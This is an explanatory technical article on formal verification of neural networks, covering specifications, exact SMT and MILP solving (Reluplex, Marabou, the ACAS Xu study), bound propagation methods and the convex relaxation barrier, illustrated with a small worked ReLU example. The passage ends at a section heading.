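# Formal verification of neural networks: what exact and symbolic methods can and cannot certify

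## What a verification query asks and what an answer proves

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. The set is usually infinite, so it is impossible to run the network on every input. Such proofs became attractive when researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can change the class a network assigns to it, and when engineers began to consider networks as controllers for cars and aircraft, where a rare error can kill people. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described an early trial on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs.

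### Networks and specifications

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each passing its output to the next. A layer computes several weighted sums of its input numbers, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple function, called the activation, to each result. A layer with weight matrix A, constants b and activation f thus turns x into f(Ax + b), and each entry of the output is the value of one neuron. Training fixes the weights and constants, and verification concerns the resulting mathematical function. Much verification work deals with the activation ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

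Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ + h₂

At the input (1, 0) both neurons have the value 1, so y = 2. For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is the largest of 0, a, b and a + b, so y is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of these can exceed 2 when both inputs are between −1 and 1, so the true maximum of y is 2.

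It is seldom possible to tell what a trained network computes by inspecting its weights, even if the network is tiny. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) compares two networks with identical wiring and three ReLU neurons each. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It outputs 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), which looks like a rough maximum, but it outputs 92.79 for (4, 93). It is hard to tell from the weights what function it computes in general.

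A specification is the property to be proved. It consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. The most natural requirement for an image classifier, that it label dogs as dogs, cannot be a specification because, as Bollig points out, nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog. Bollig adds that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Verification therefore uses narrower requirements that can be stated exactly.

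The most familiar of them is local robustness, the property that no change of at most a given size to one input alters the network's classification. A classifier has one output per class, and class(x) is the class whose output is largest at x. For an input x and a size ε, local robustness requires:

for all x′ with maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε:  class(x′) = class(x)

The expression before the colon limits how much any single coordinate can change. For a photograph, every colour value of every pixel may change by up to ε at the same time. The specification includes how change is measured. Bollig limits the sum of all the changes, which admits far fewer images for the same ε.

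A certificate is a proved statement about every case in a stated set, and it covers only that set. A robustness certificate for one photograph does not cover another photograph, or the same one rotated by a few degrees. It also does not rule out a hidden trigger, a single pattern that sends many different inputs to one class. The formula above can hold even when the network classifies x incorrectly, so benchmarks usually replace class(x) with the true label.

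A different kind of specification, monotonicity, requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output. This is desirable in a network that estimates how many rows a database query will return. A controller may also have to keep an output within a range. For example, Katz and colleagues required the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1500 whenever the other aircraft is at least about 56,000 feet away and much slower.

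### Why the verifier looks for a violation

All these properties have the form "for every allowed input, the output condition holds". A verification query consists of a network and a specification, and the verifier tests the negation of the property by searching for an allowed input that violates it. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) adopt this convention, and the names of the two definite answers, from programs that solve logical formulas. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that a violating input exists, so the property fails. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds for every allowed input.

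If the example network is required to keep y below 2.5, the query is whether some allowed input gives y ≥ 2.5. The maximum of y is 2, so the answer is UNSAT and the requirement is proved. If y must instead stay below 1.5, the query is whether some allowed input gives y ≥ 1.5. The answer is SAT, with the input (1, 0) as a witness.

For a robustness query, the verifier must look for an x′ within the allowed distance at which any other class scores at least as high as the right one, so a classifier with ten classes can fail in nine ways. A monotonicity query compares two inputs, so it contains two copies of the same network. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language in which researchers exchange queries, could not express that directly. It also lacked a precise definition, and verifiers came to accept incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) supplied the definition and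 added queries over several networks. It also lets users state whether the verifier may treat the network as calculating with exact real numbers. This common simplification can make a proof wrong for a deployed network that rounds.

A SAT answer is easier for someone else to check than an UNSAT answer because it comes with a witness. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) observes that one can check a witness by running it through the network and looking at the output. So when two verifiers in the competition disagree, the one that reported a violation must produce an input that violates the specification. An UNSAT answer has no such input, so checking it requires an argument that covers the whole input set, like the one above for the maximum of y. For a real network, that argument may branch into a large tree of cases.

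### Sound, complete and undecided

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A program that returned "unknown" for every query would be sound, and one that chose SAT or UNSAT at random would be complete.

In practice, a complete method may run out of time and leave a query open. Each problem in VNN-COMP has a time limit, and timeouts are common on networks near the edge of what verifiers can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a run of 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which went on to win that year's competition, had up to 1,000 seconds per query. It timed out on 2,994 queries, including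 14% of those for one network.

An incomplete method can finish early without a definite answer. Suppose a method can guarantee only that y in the example network never exceeds 3. This limit is correct, but it doesn't show whether y can reach 2.5, so the method has to return "unknown" even though the property is true. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state, in which the limits include every output the network can produce along with some it can't, and the property fails only for some of the outputs it can't produce.

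A timeout or an "unknown" proves nothing about the network, but a false answer is much worse, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points, an undecided query earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

### Tests, failed attacks and estimates

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking factual claims, contrasts a test-set score with a certificate, which addresses whether any input in a declared set can change a component's output. A test covers only the inputs it runs, and these sets are far too large to test in full. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses small colour images with 3,072 values each and lets every value move by up to one step in either direction on the usual 256-step scale. Counting only whole steps, a single image can have as many as 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

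An adversarial attack searches for violations more effectively than random testing. It starts from an input in the allowed set and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that most lowers the score of the correct class. A successful attack finds a witness, which settles the query. Brix and colleagues stress that a failed attack does not settle it, and Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks in *SoundnessBench* that demonstrate this. They chose particular inputs in advance, then trained each network to misclassify them while correctly classifying the other nearby inputs that attacks could reach. Next they ran strong attacks, one of them with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted error that any attack found. Across 26 networks, 206 planted errors remained. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the planted inputs were on average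 less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, although the allowed change was 0.2 in one network and 0.5 in the other. The networks are small and purpose-built, so these results don't show how often attacks miss errors in ordinary networks, but even one remaining error shows that an attack can fail when a violation exists.

Random sampling supports a third kind of statement, about how common violations are. The requirement that y in the example network stay below 1.99 is false, but the inputs that violate it fill only about 0.25% of the square of allowed inputs, so a hundred inputs drawn at random would include none of them about 78% of the time. Someone who drew a thousand and found no violation could conclude with 95% confidence that violations make up less than 0.3% of the square. That conclusion would be correct even though the requirement is false. A low rate is enough for some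 purposes, but it gives little assurance against an adversary, who does not pick inputs at random.

Not every answer from a competition entry is a proof. SobolBox samples a network, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation and returns UNSAT if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider than the range found. NNV, another entry, has an option that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

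### The main families of methods

Exact solving translates the network and the query into constraints for a general-purpose solver. This can be an SMT solver, which decides logical formulas that mix true-or-false choices with arithmetic, or a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which optimises under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Both methods are complete, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network.

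Bound propagation takes much less computation. It finds guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, and proves the property if the bounds on the output are tight enough. Bounds alone can never supply a witness, so developers often pair the method with an attack. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, attacks first, then propagates bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither step settles the query. It returned UNSAT on 544 queries in the main track, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound. Branch and bound splits a query into cases and discards each case once its bounds prove the property, so bounds that are too loose for the whole set may still suffice for each case. Some of the gap between the two tools probably comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

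Sampling-based certificates, chiefly those from randomised smoothing, are computed from the network's outputs on many randomly perturbed copies of one input. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) classes them as probabilistic certificates. Such a certificate covers every input within a given distance of the original, unlike the thousand clean samples above, but the procedure has a small, stated chance of error.

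| Method family | What it guarantees | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solving (SMT, MILP) | A proof for the whole input set, or a witness | Yes, but the time needed can grow exponentially |
| Bound propagation | Limits that contain every possible output; a proof when they are tight enough | No; loose limits end in "unknown" |
| Branch and bound | A proof once every case is closed, or a witness | Yes for ReLU networks, given enough time |
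| Sampling-based certificates | Robustness within a stated distance, with a stated high probability | No |

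## Exact checking with SMT and mixed-integer solvers

If a specification uses only linear conditions, the query for a ReLU network consists of linear equations and inequalities plus one either-or choice per neuron. Exact methods pass this query to an SMT or MILP solver.

### From a network to a formula

Let z be the weighted sum that enters a neuron and h the value that leaves it. Then h = ReLU(z) means the same as:

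(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)

The neuron is active in the left-hand case and inactive in the right-hand one. At z = 0 both cases apply, which does no harm because h is 0 either way. For the small example network and the requirement that y stay below 2.5, the whole formula is:

- Inputs: −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- Weighted sums: z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- Neuron 1: (z₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ = z₁) or (z₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0)
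- Neuron 2: (z₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ = z₂) or (z₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0)
- Output: y = h₁ + h₂
- Violation: y ≥ 2.5

Once someone picks a state for each neuron, the word "or" disappears and only linear constraints remain. Finding the largest y under linear constraints is a linear programme, a standard problem for which fast algorithms exist. Suppose neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 inactive. Then y = x₁ + x₂, and the task is to maximise x₁ + x₂ with both inputs between −1 and 1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The answer is 2, at the input (1, 1). The example has four such cases:

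| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | y in this case | Largest y | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 | (1, 0) |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | (1, −1) |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

Every input falls into at least one of the four cases, and y stays below 2.5 in all four, so the answer is UNSAT and the requirement holds.

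A neuron needs this treatment only if it is unstable, meaning that z is positive for some allowed inputs and negative for others. Both neurons in the example are unstable. N unstable neurons give up to 2ᴺ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for N = 300, so an exact verifier is useful only if it can rule out many cases at a time.

### The DPLL(T) loop

SMT solvers use an architecture called DPLL(T). DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the underlying search over true-or-false choices, and T stands for a theory, which here is linear arithmetic. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) describes how the architecture combines two programs. A Boolean solver treats each arithmetic statement as a symbol that is either true or false. It chooses values one at a time and works out what each choice implies by logic alone. A theory solver checks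 whether the chosen statements can all hold as arithmetic. If they can't, it returns a set of conflicting choices, and the Boolean solver adds a rule against that combination, backs up and continues. The result is SAT if a complete set of choices passes the arithmetic check, or UNSAT if the rules exclude every combination.

In the example, the Boolean solver might start by making neuron 1 inactive. Then h₁ = 0, so y = h₂. Since x₁ − x₂ is at most 2, so is h₂, and y cannot reach 2.5. The theory solver can detect this before the Boolean solver chooses a state for neuron 2, so one check removes two of the four cases. The Boolean solver then adds the rule that neuron 1 must be active. By the same argument, neuron 2 must be active too, and in the one remaining case y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. This takes three checks instead of four linear programmes. The saving is small here but becomes large when each rule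 removes millions of cases.

A rule that mentions fewer choices excludes more combinations. The theory solver could forbid the entire combination it received, but Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that such a rule may contain thousands of statements, and it would exclude little else. A short explanation also lets the solver back up past recent choices that played no part in the conflict. *MUC-G4* (2025), which applies SMT solving to compressed networks, describes this learning from conflicts as a key advance in Boolean solvers. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), the verifier keeps the learned rules when a later query narrows an earlier one, since a combination of neuron states that was impossible before is still impossible.

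### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues found in 2017 that general-purpose SMT solvers did badly on neural networks. When a formula encodes each ReLU as an "or" of its two linear cases, the Boolean solver tends to work through the combinations of cases, and the exponential worst case occurs in practice. Reluplex instead treats ReLU as its own type of constraint and delays choosing between the two cases for as long as possible.

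It builds on simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programmes. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. The equations hold at every step, but some variables may temporarily lie outside their bounds. The algorithm picks one of these, moves it back inside and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. If no other variable has room to move, the constraints contradict each other. Reluplex extends the same tolerance to ReLUs: z and h are separate variables, and for a while h may differ from max(0, z). The procedure is:

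1. If a variable is out of bounds, correct it with simplex steps.
2. If all bounds hold but some pair has h ≠ max(0, z), change z to fit h or h to fit z. This may push other variables out of bounds, in which case return to step 1.
3. If the same pair has needed repair too often, split: search once with z ≥ 0 and once with z ≤ 0.
4. Answer SAT when all bounds and all pairs hold, and UNSAT when every branch has ended in a contradiction.

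The query "can y reach 1.5?" on the example network shows the repairs at work. One possible run looks like this:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to its lower bound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Change z₁ to fit h₁ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Bring x₁ back to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
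| Change z₂ to fit h₂ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The last row satisfies every constraint, so the answer is SAT with the witness (0.75, 0.75), and Reluplex never had to split. A different final repair, raising h₂ to 0.5 with y held at 1.5, would have lowered h₁ to 1 and broken the first pair again. Because repairs can keep undoing one another, the program counts them and splits on a pair when its count reaches 5, which also guarantees that the search ends. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment.

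Splitting on one ReLU can also settle others. Each split tightens a bound, and propagating that bound through the equations may show that another z cannot change sign. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex can also undo several splits at once when it finds a contradiction. If the contradiction appears after eight nested splits but already followed from the first five, Reluplex discards splits six to eight without exploring their alternatives.

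### The ACAS Xu study

Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The system looked up its advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers were exploring a replacement made of 45 neural networks. The networks have 300 ReLUs each and together take up less than 3 megabytes. There is one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

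Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight easy queries, all of which had a satisfying input. The time limit was four hours. Reluplex solved each query in 93 seconds or less. Two of the SMT solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none. Gurobi solved three almost instantly and ran out of time on the other five.

They then checked ten safety and consistency properties. The times below are totals over all the networks that gave a definite answer.

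| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Violated by 35, proved for 1 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
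| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
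| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The two violated properties were handled differently. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers concluded that violating property 2 was acceptable, so the specification needed correcting. The input that violated property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

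Property 1 took 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. Proof time depended heavily on the size of the input set. For one input, proving robustness to changes of up to 0.01 took 6 seconds, while changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. Reluplex was a big advance at the time, since earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. However, it used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that this left soundness without a guarantee, so its results were not quite mathematical proofs.

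### Marabou

Marabou, released in 2019, is a rewrite of Reluplex by an overlapping team. It has its own simplex engine, whereas Reluplex used an external one, and it supports piecewise-linear functions other than ReLU, such as the maximum of several numbers. It also uses the network's layer structure to compute bounds, whereas Reluplex computed them from one equation at a time. When a query takes too long, Marabou can split the input region and check the parts separately, on several processors if available.

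*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the current version of the solver uses a procedure called DeepSoI by default instead of the Reluplex repairs. DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLU pairs are from consistency and tries to reduce that total to zero, so it works on the pairs together instead of one by one. A total of zero means that it has found a satisfying input. If it cannot reduce the total any further, the solver splits on the neuron that appears to affect the total most.

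Marabou 2.0 reduces the computation needed for each split by introducing an extra variable s = h − z for every ReLU, with s ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0. Setting the upper bound of s to 0 makes the neuron active, and setting the upper bound of h to 0 makes it inactive. Splits therefore add no equations, so simplex never has to rebuild its tables. This change alone cut the engine's running time by more than half. The solver also recomputes bounds through the whole network each time it reaches a new case.

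Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Each query ran on one processor core with a one-hour limit. Wu and colleagues chose applications that both versions support, so the comparison leaves out most of the new features. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original Reluplex algorithm to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image.

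### The mixed-integer encoding

A MILP expresses the either-or choice with a number. Suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require:

h ≥ z,  h ≥ 0,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a),  h ≤ ua

If a = 1, the third constraint becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, it forces h = z, and h ≥ 0 then makes z non-negative. The fourth constraint becomes h ≤ u, which always holds. If a = 0, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and z ≤ 0, while the third only requires 0 ≤ z − l. The two values of a reproduce the active and inactive cases exactly. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because h = z throughout if l ≥ 0 and h = 0 throughout if u ≤ 0.

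Any valid l and u give the right answer, but loose ones make the search longer. A MILP solver begins by letting every a take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear programme whose maximum may be too high but never too low. If the maximum is at or above 2.5, the solver fixes one a at 0 and then at 1, solving the programme again each time. In the example, the tightest bounds on both z₁ and z₂ are −2 and 2. With these, the first maximum of y is 3. Fixing a₁ = 0 lowers it to 2, which closes that branch, but fixing a₁ = 1 leaves it at 3, so the solver must also fix a₂ in that branch. It solves five linear programmes in all. If the bounds were −10 and 10, the first maximum would be 11. Neither value of a₁ would bring it below 6, so the solver would have to try all four combinations of a₁ and a₂, solving seven linear programmes in all.

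This casts some doubt on Gurobi's poor result in the Reluplex study, where Katz and colleagues gave the solver an encoding with one "very large positive constant" in place of the individual bounds. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used the constraints above and put a lot of effort into tightening l and u. Its verifier starts with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions to z. It then solves linear programmes for tighter bounds only if the sign of z is still undetermined, because tighter bounds on a stable neuron would not change its encoding.

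They measured how much each of these ideas sped up verification on a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs, where every pixel, scaled from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.1. The full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When it computed bounds for all possible images rather than only the allowed ones, it took 58 seconds. When it replaced l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, it took 4,598 seconds. Most of that increase came from computing the bounds, but the search also grew from about 2 linear programmes per image to 1,279.

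On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex did. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the hardware may have differed, but that could hardly account for such a large gap. They also settled every test image for the 4,804-ReLU classifier, finding a misclassified input within the allowed distance for 4.38% of the images and proving robustness for the rest. A strong attack had found violations for only 4.11%.

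The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs. The solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the test images. But this network had been trained to make certification easier, and it misclassified 73% of the unmodified test images. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method could handle an accurate network of the same size.

### Where exact solvers break down

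The number of unstable neurons predicts running time much better than network size does. Tjeng and colleagues recorded both for five networks that classify digits, again with changes of up to 0.1, and counted how many of the nine wrong digits the bounds alone could exclude.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Wrong digits excluded, on average | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
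| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Two hidden layers, trained on attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long to check as the other. The network with 500 ReLUs was the slowest, even though another network has almost 100 times as many. It had slightly fewer unstable neurons than that larger network, so the number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the difference in time. Its bounds never ruled out any of the wrong digits, so the solver had to consider all nine possible misclassifications.

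Exact solvers work less well on ordinary networks. Training for robustness tends to leave few unstable neurons near a typical input, but a network trained only for accuracy may have many more. A larger ε also makes more neurons unstable. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that always avoids exponential running time.

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and tanh, which Bollig lists among the common activation functions, are not piecewise linear, so no finite number of straight pieces reproduces them exactly. Marabou 2.0 starts with linear constraints that enclose the curve. If the solver returns a solution that does not lie on the curve, the program adds constraints that exclude that solution and tries again. This can settle many queries, but nothing limits the number of rounds, so the verifier may never reach a definite answer. Softmax turns a list of scores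 into probabilities and preserves their order, so a verifier can leave it out at the end of a classifier and compare the scores directly. Softmax is much harder to handle in the middle of a network, where later layers depend on its exact values.

Even a modest number of cases can take too long to check if each one requires solving a large linear programme. In the experiment with −M and M, the search took about a tenth of a second per linear programme on a network of 4,804 ReLUs. At that rate a million cases would take more than a day, and larger networks mean larger programmes. Computing good bounds also takes time, accounting for 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds per image in the full method of Tjeng and colleagues.

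Some current tools still use exact solvers. Ladner and colleagues list thirteen verifiers in the 2026 competition. Marabou is not among them, but NeuralSAT is, and it uses the DPLL(T) architecture. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks and computes l and u by bound propagation.

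## Bounding the outputs and splitting into cases

Most current verifiers bound the outputs first and split a query into cases only when those bounds are too loose, which avoids much of the case search.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, keeps one lower and one upper bound for every value in the network. Suppose the inputs of a layer have midpoints c, and each input can differ from its midpoint by up to the matching entry of r. Then the weighted sums Ax + b have midpoints Ac + b and can differ from them by up to |A|r, where |A| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so bounds l and u on z become bounds ReLU(l) and ReLU(u) on h. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

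In the example network, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. It allows both to equal 2 at once, although h₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1). The bound of 4 is therefore too loose to prove that y stays below 2.5.

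### Zonotopes and star sets

Zonotopes track dependencies between neurons by writing each value as a midpoint plus multiples of shared variables e₁, e₂ and so on, which range from −1 to 1. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂. Their sum is 2e₁, which lies between −2 and 2, whereas adding the separate intervals for z₁ and z₂ would give a range of −4 to 4.

A zonotope cannot represent the bend in ReLU, so the method encloses the bend in a strip between two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position within the strip. For z between −2 and 2, the strip runs from z/2 to z/2 + 1. This gives h₁ = z₁/2 + ½ + ½e₃ and h₂ = z₂/2 + ½ + ½e₄, so y = e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is tighter than the one from intervals, but the lower bound is looser, because the strip contains negative values that ReLU never produces.

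A star set also restricts the shared variables with linear inequalities, so it can enclose ReLU in a triangle instead of a strip, using the three conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ z/2 + 1. This puts y between 0 and 3. Finding these tighter bounds takes longer because it requires solving a linear programme, while the bounds of a zonotope are simple sums.

Star sets also allow an exact analysis. Whenever a ReLU is unstable, the verifier cuts the star at z = 0 and continues with both pieces, which produces four stars in the example. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists two tools built on star sets, nnenum and NNV, and two built on zonotopes, CORA and PyRAT. NNV's exact mode can return the complete set of violating inputs, whereas most verifiers return only one such input.

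### Linear bounds and their free slopes

CROWN and DeepPoly enclose each unstable neuron between two lines that need not be parallel:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line passes through the points (l, 0) and (u, u), so it is the lowest straight line that stays above ReLU over the range. The lower line passes through the origin with a free slope α. The two methods were developed separately, but *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes them as mathematically identical.

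To find an upper bound on an output, the verifier works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values h.
2. Replace each h that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each h that has a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear expression in z.
3. Replace each z by the weighted sum that defines it, which gives an expression in the previous layer's values.
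4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then put each input at whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

The lines depend on l and u for every neuron, so the verifier first runs the same procedure on each hidden neuron, treating it as the output.

In the example, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1. Adding them gives y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2. Since x₁ is at most 1, y ≤ 3. The MILP solver's first maximum was also 3, because allowing its binary variables to take fractional values gives exactly the triangle described above.

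The lower bound on y depends on the free slopes. If both neurons have slope α, then y ≥ α(z₁ + z₂) = 2αx₁, which can be as low as −2α. A slope of 1 gives y ≥ −2, a slope of ½ gives y ≥ −1, as the zonotope did, and a slope of 0 gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. In a deeper network, the best slope differs from neuron to neuron, and the slopes also affect upper bounds because step 2 uses the lower line wherever a weight is negative.

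CROWN and DeepPoly usually set each slope to 0 or 1 by a simple rule based on l and u. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method now called α-CROWN, which improves the slopes by gradient steps, much as training improves weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any point without risking a false proof.

| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
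|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 4 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 3 |
| Star set with triangles | 0 | 3 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | 0 | 3 |
| True range | 0 | 2 |

With the best slopes, linear bounds are as tight as those from a linear programme that uses the same l and u. They can be tighter than those from verifiers that use linear programming, which normally compute l and u once, with a fast method, and keep them fixed. α-CROWN also tunes the slopes that determine l and u in the hidden layers, which narrows the triangles.

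### The convex relaxation barrier

None of these methods brings the upper bound on y below 3. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU graph between l and u, so no method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex region can be tighter. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit applies to a class of verifiers that includes interval, zonotope and CROWN-style methods. They showed that the limit also holds for methods that solve the dual problem, an equivalent optimisation over multipliers.

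They then measured how much the limit matters in practice. They solved the tightest linear programme of this kind exactly, including a separate programme for the lower and upper bound of each hidden neuron, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. These are some results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Training | ε | Attack finds an error | Exact solver cannot certify | Best relaxation cannot certify | Cheaper linear bounds cannot certify |
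|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The percentages are shares of the test images. The exact solver had one hour per image and often ran out of time on the first two networks, so their true error rates lie between the attack's figure and the solver's. For the network trained on attacks, the solver still certified images that the best relaxation could not, amounting to at least 27% of the test set. The gap nearly disappears for the third network, which had been trained to suit a relaxation of this kind. Salman and colleagues therefore noted that the barrier need not prevent progress if training produces networks that loose bounds can certify.

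The example network shows where the looseness comes from. At the input (1, 1), z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0. The triangle for neuron 1 correctly forces h₁ = 2, but the triangle for neuron 2 allows any h₂ from 0 to 1, so y can appear to be 3. In a deep network this happens at every unstable neuron, and the errors build up because loose bounds in one layer widen the triangles in the next.

### Relaxing neurons together

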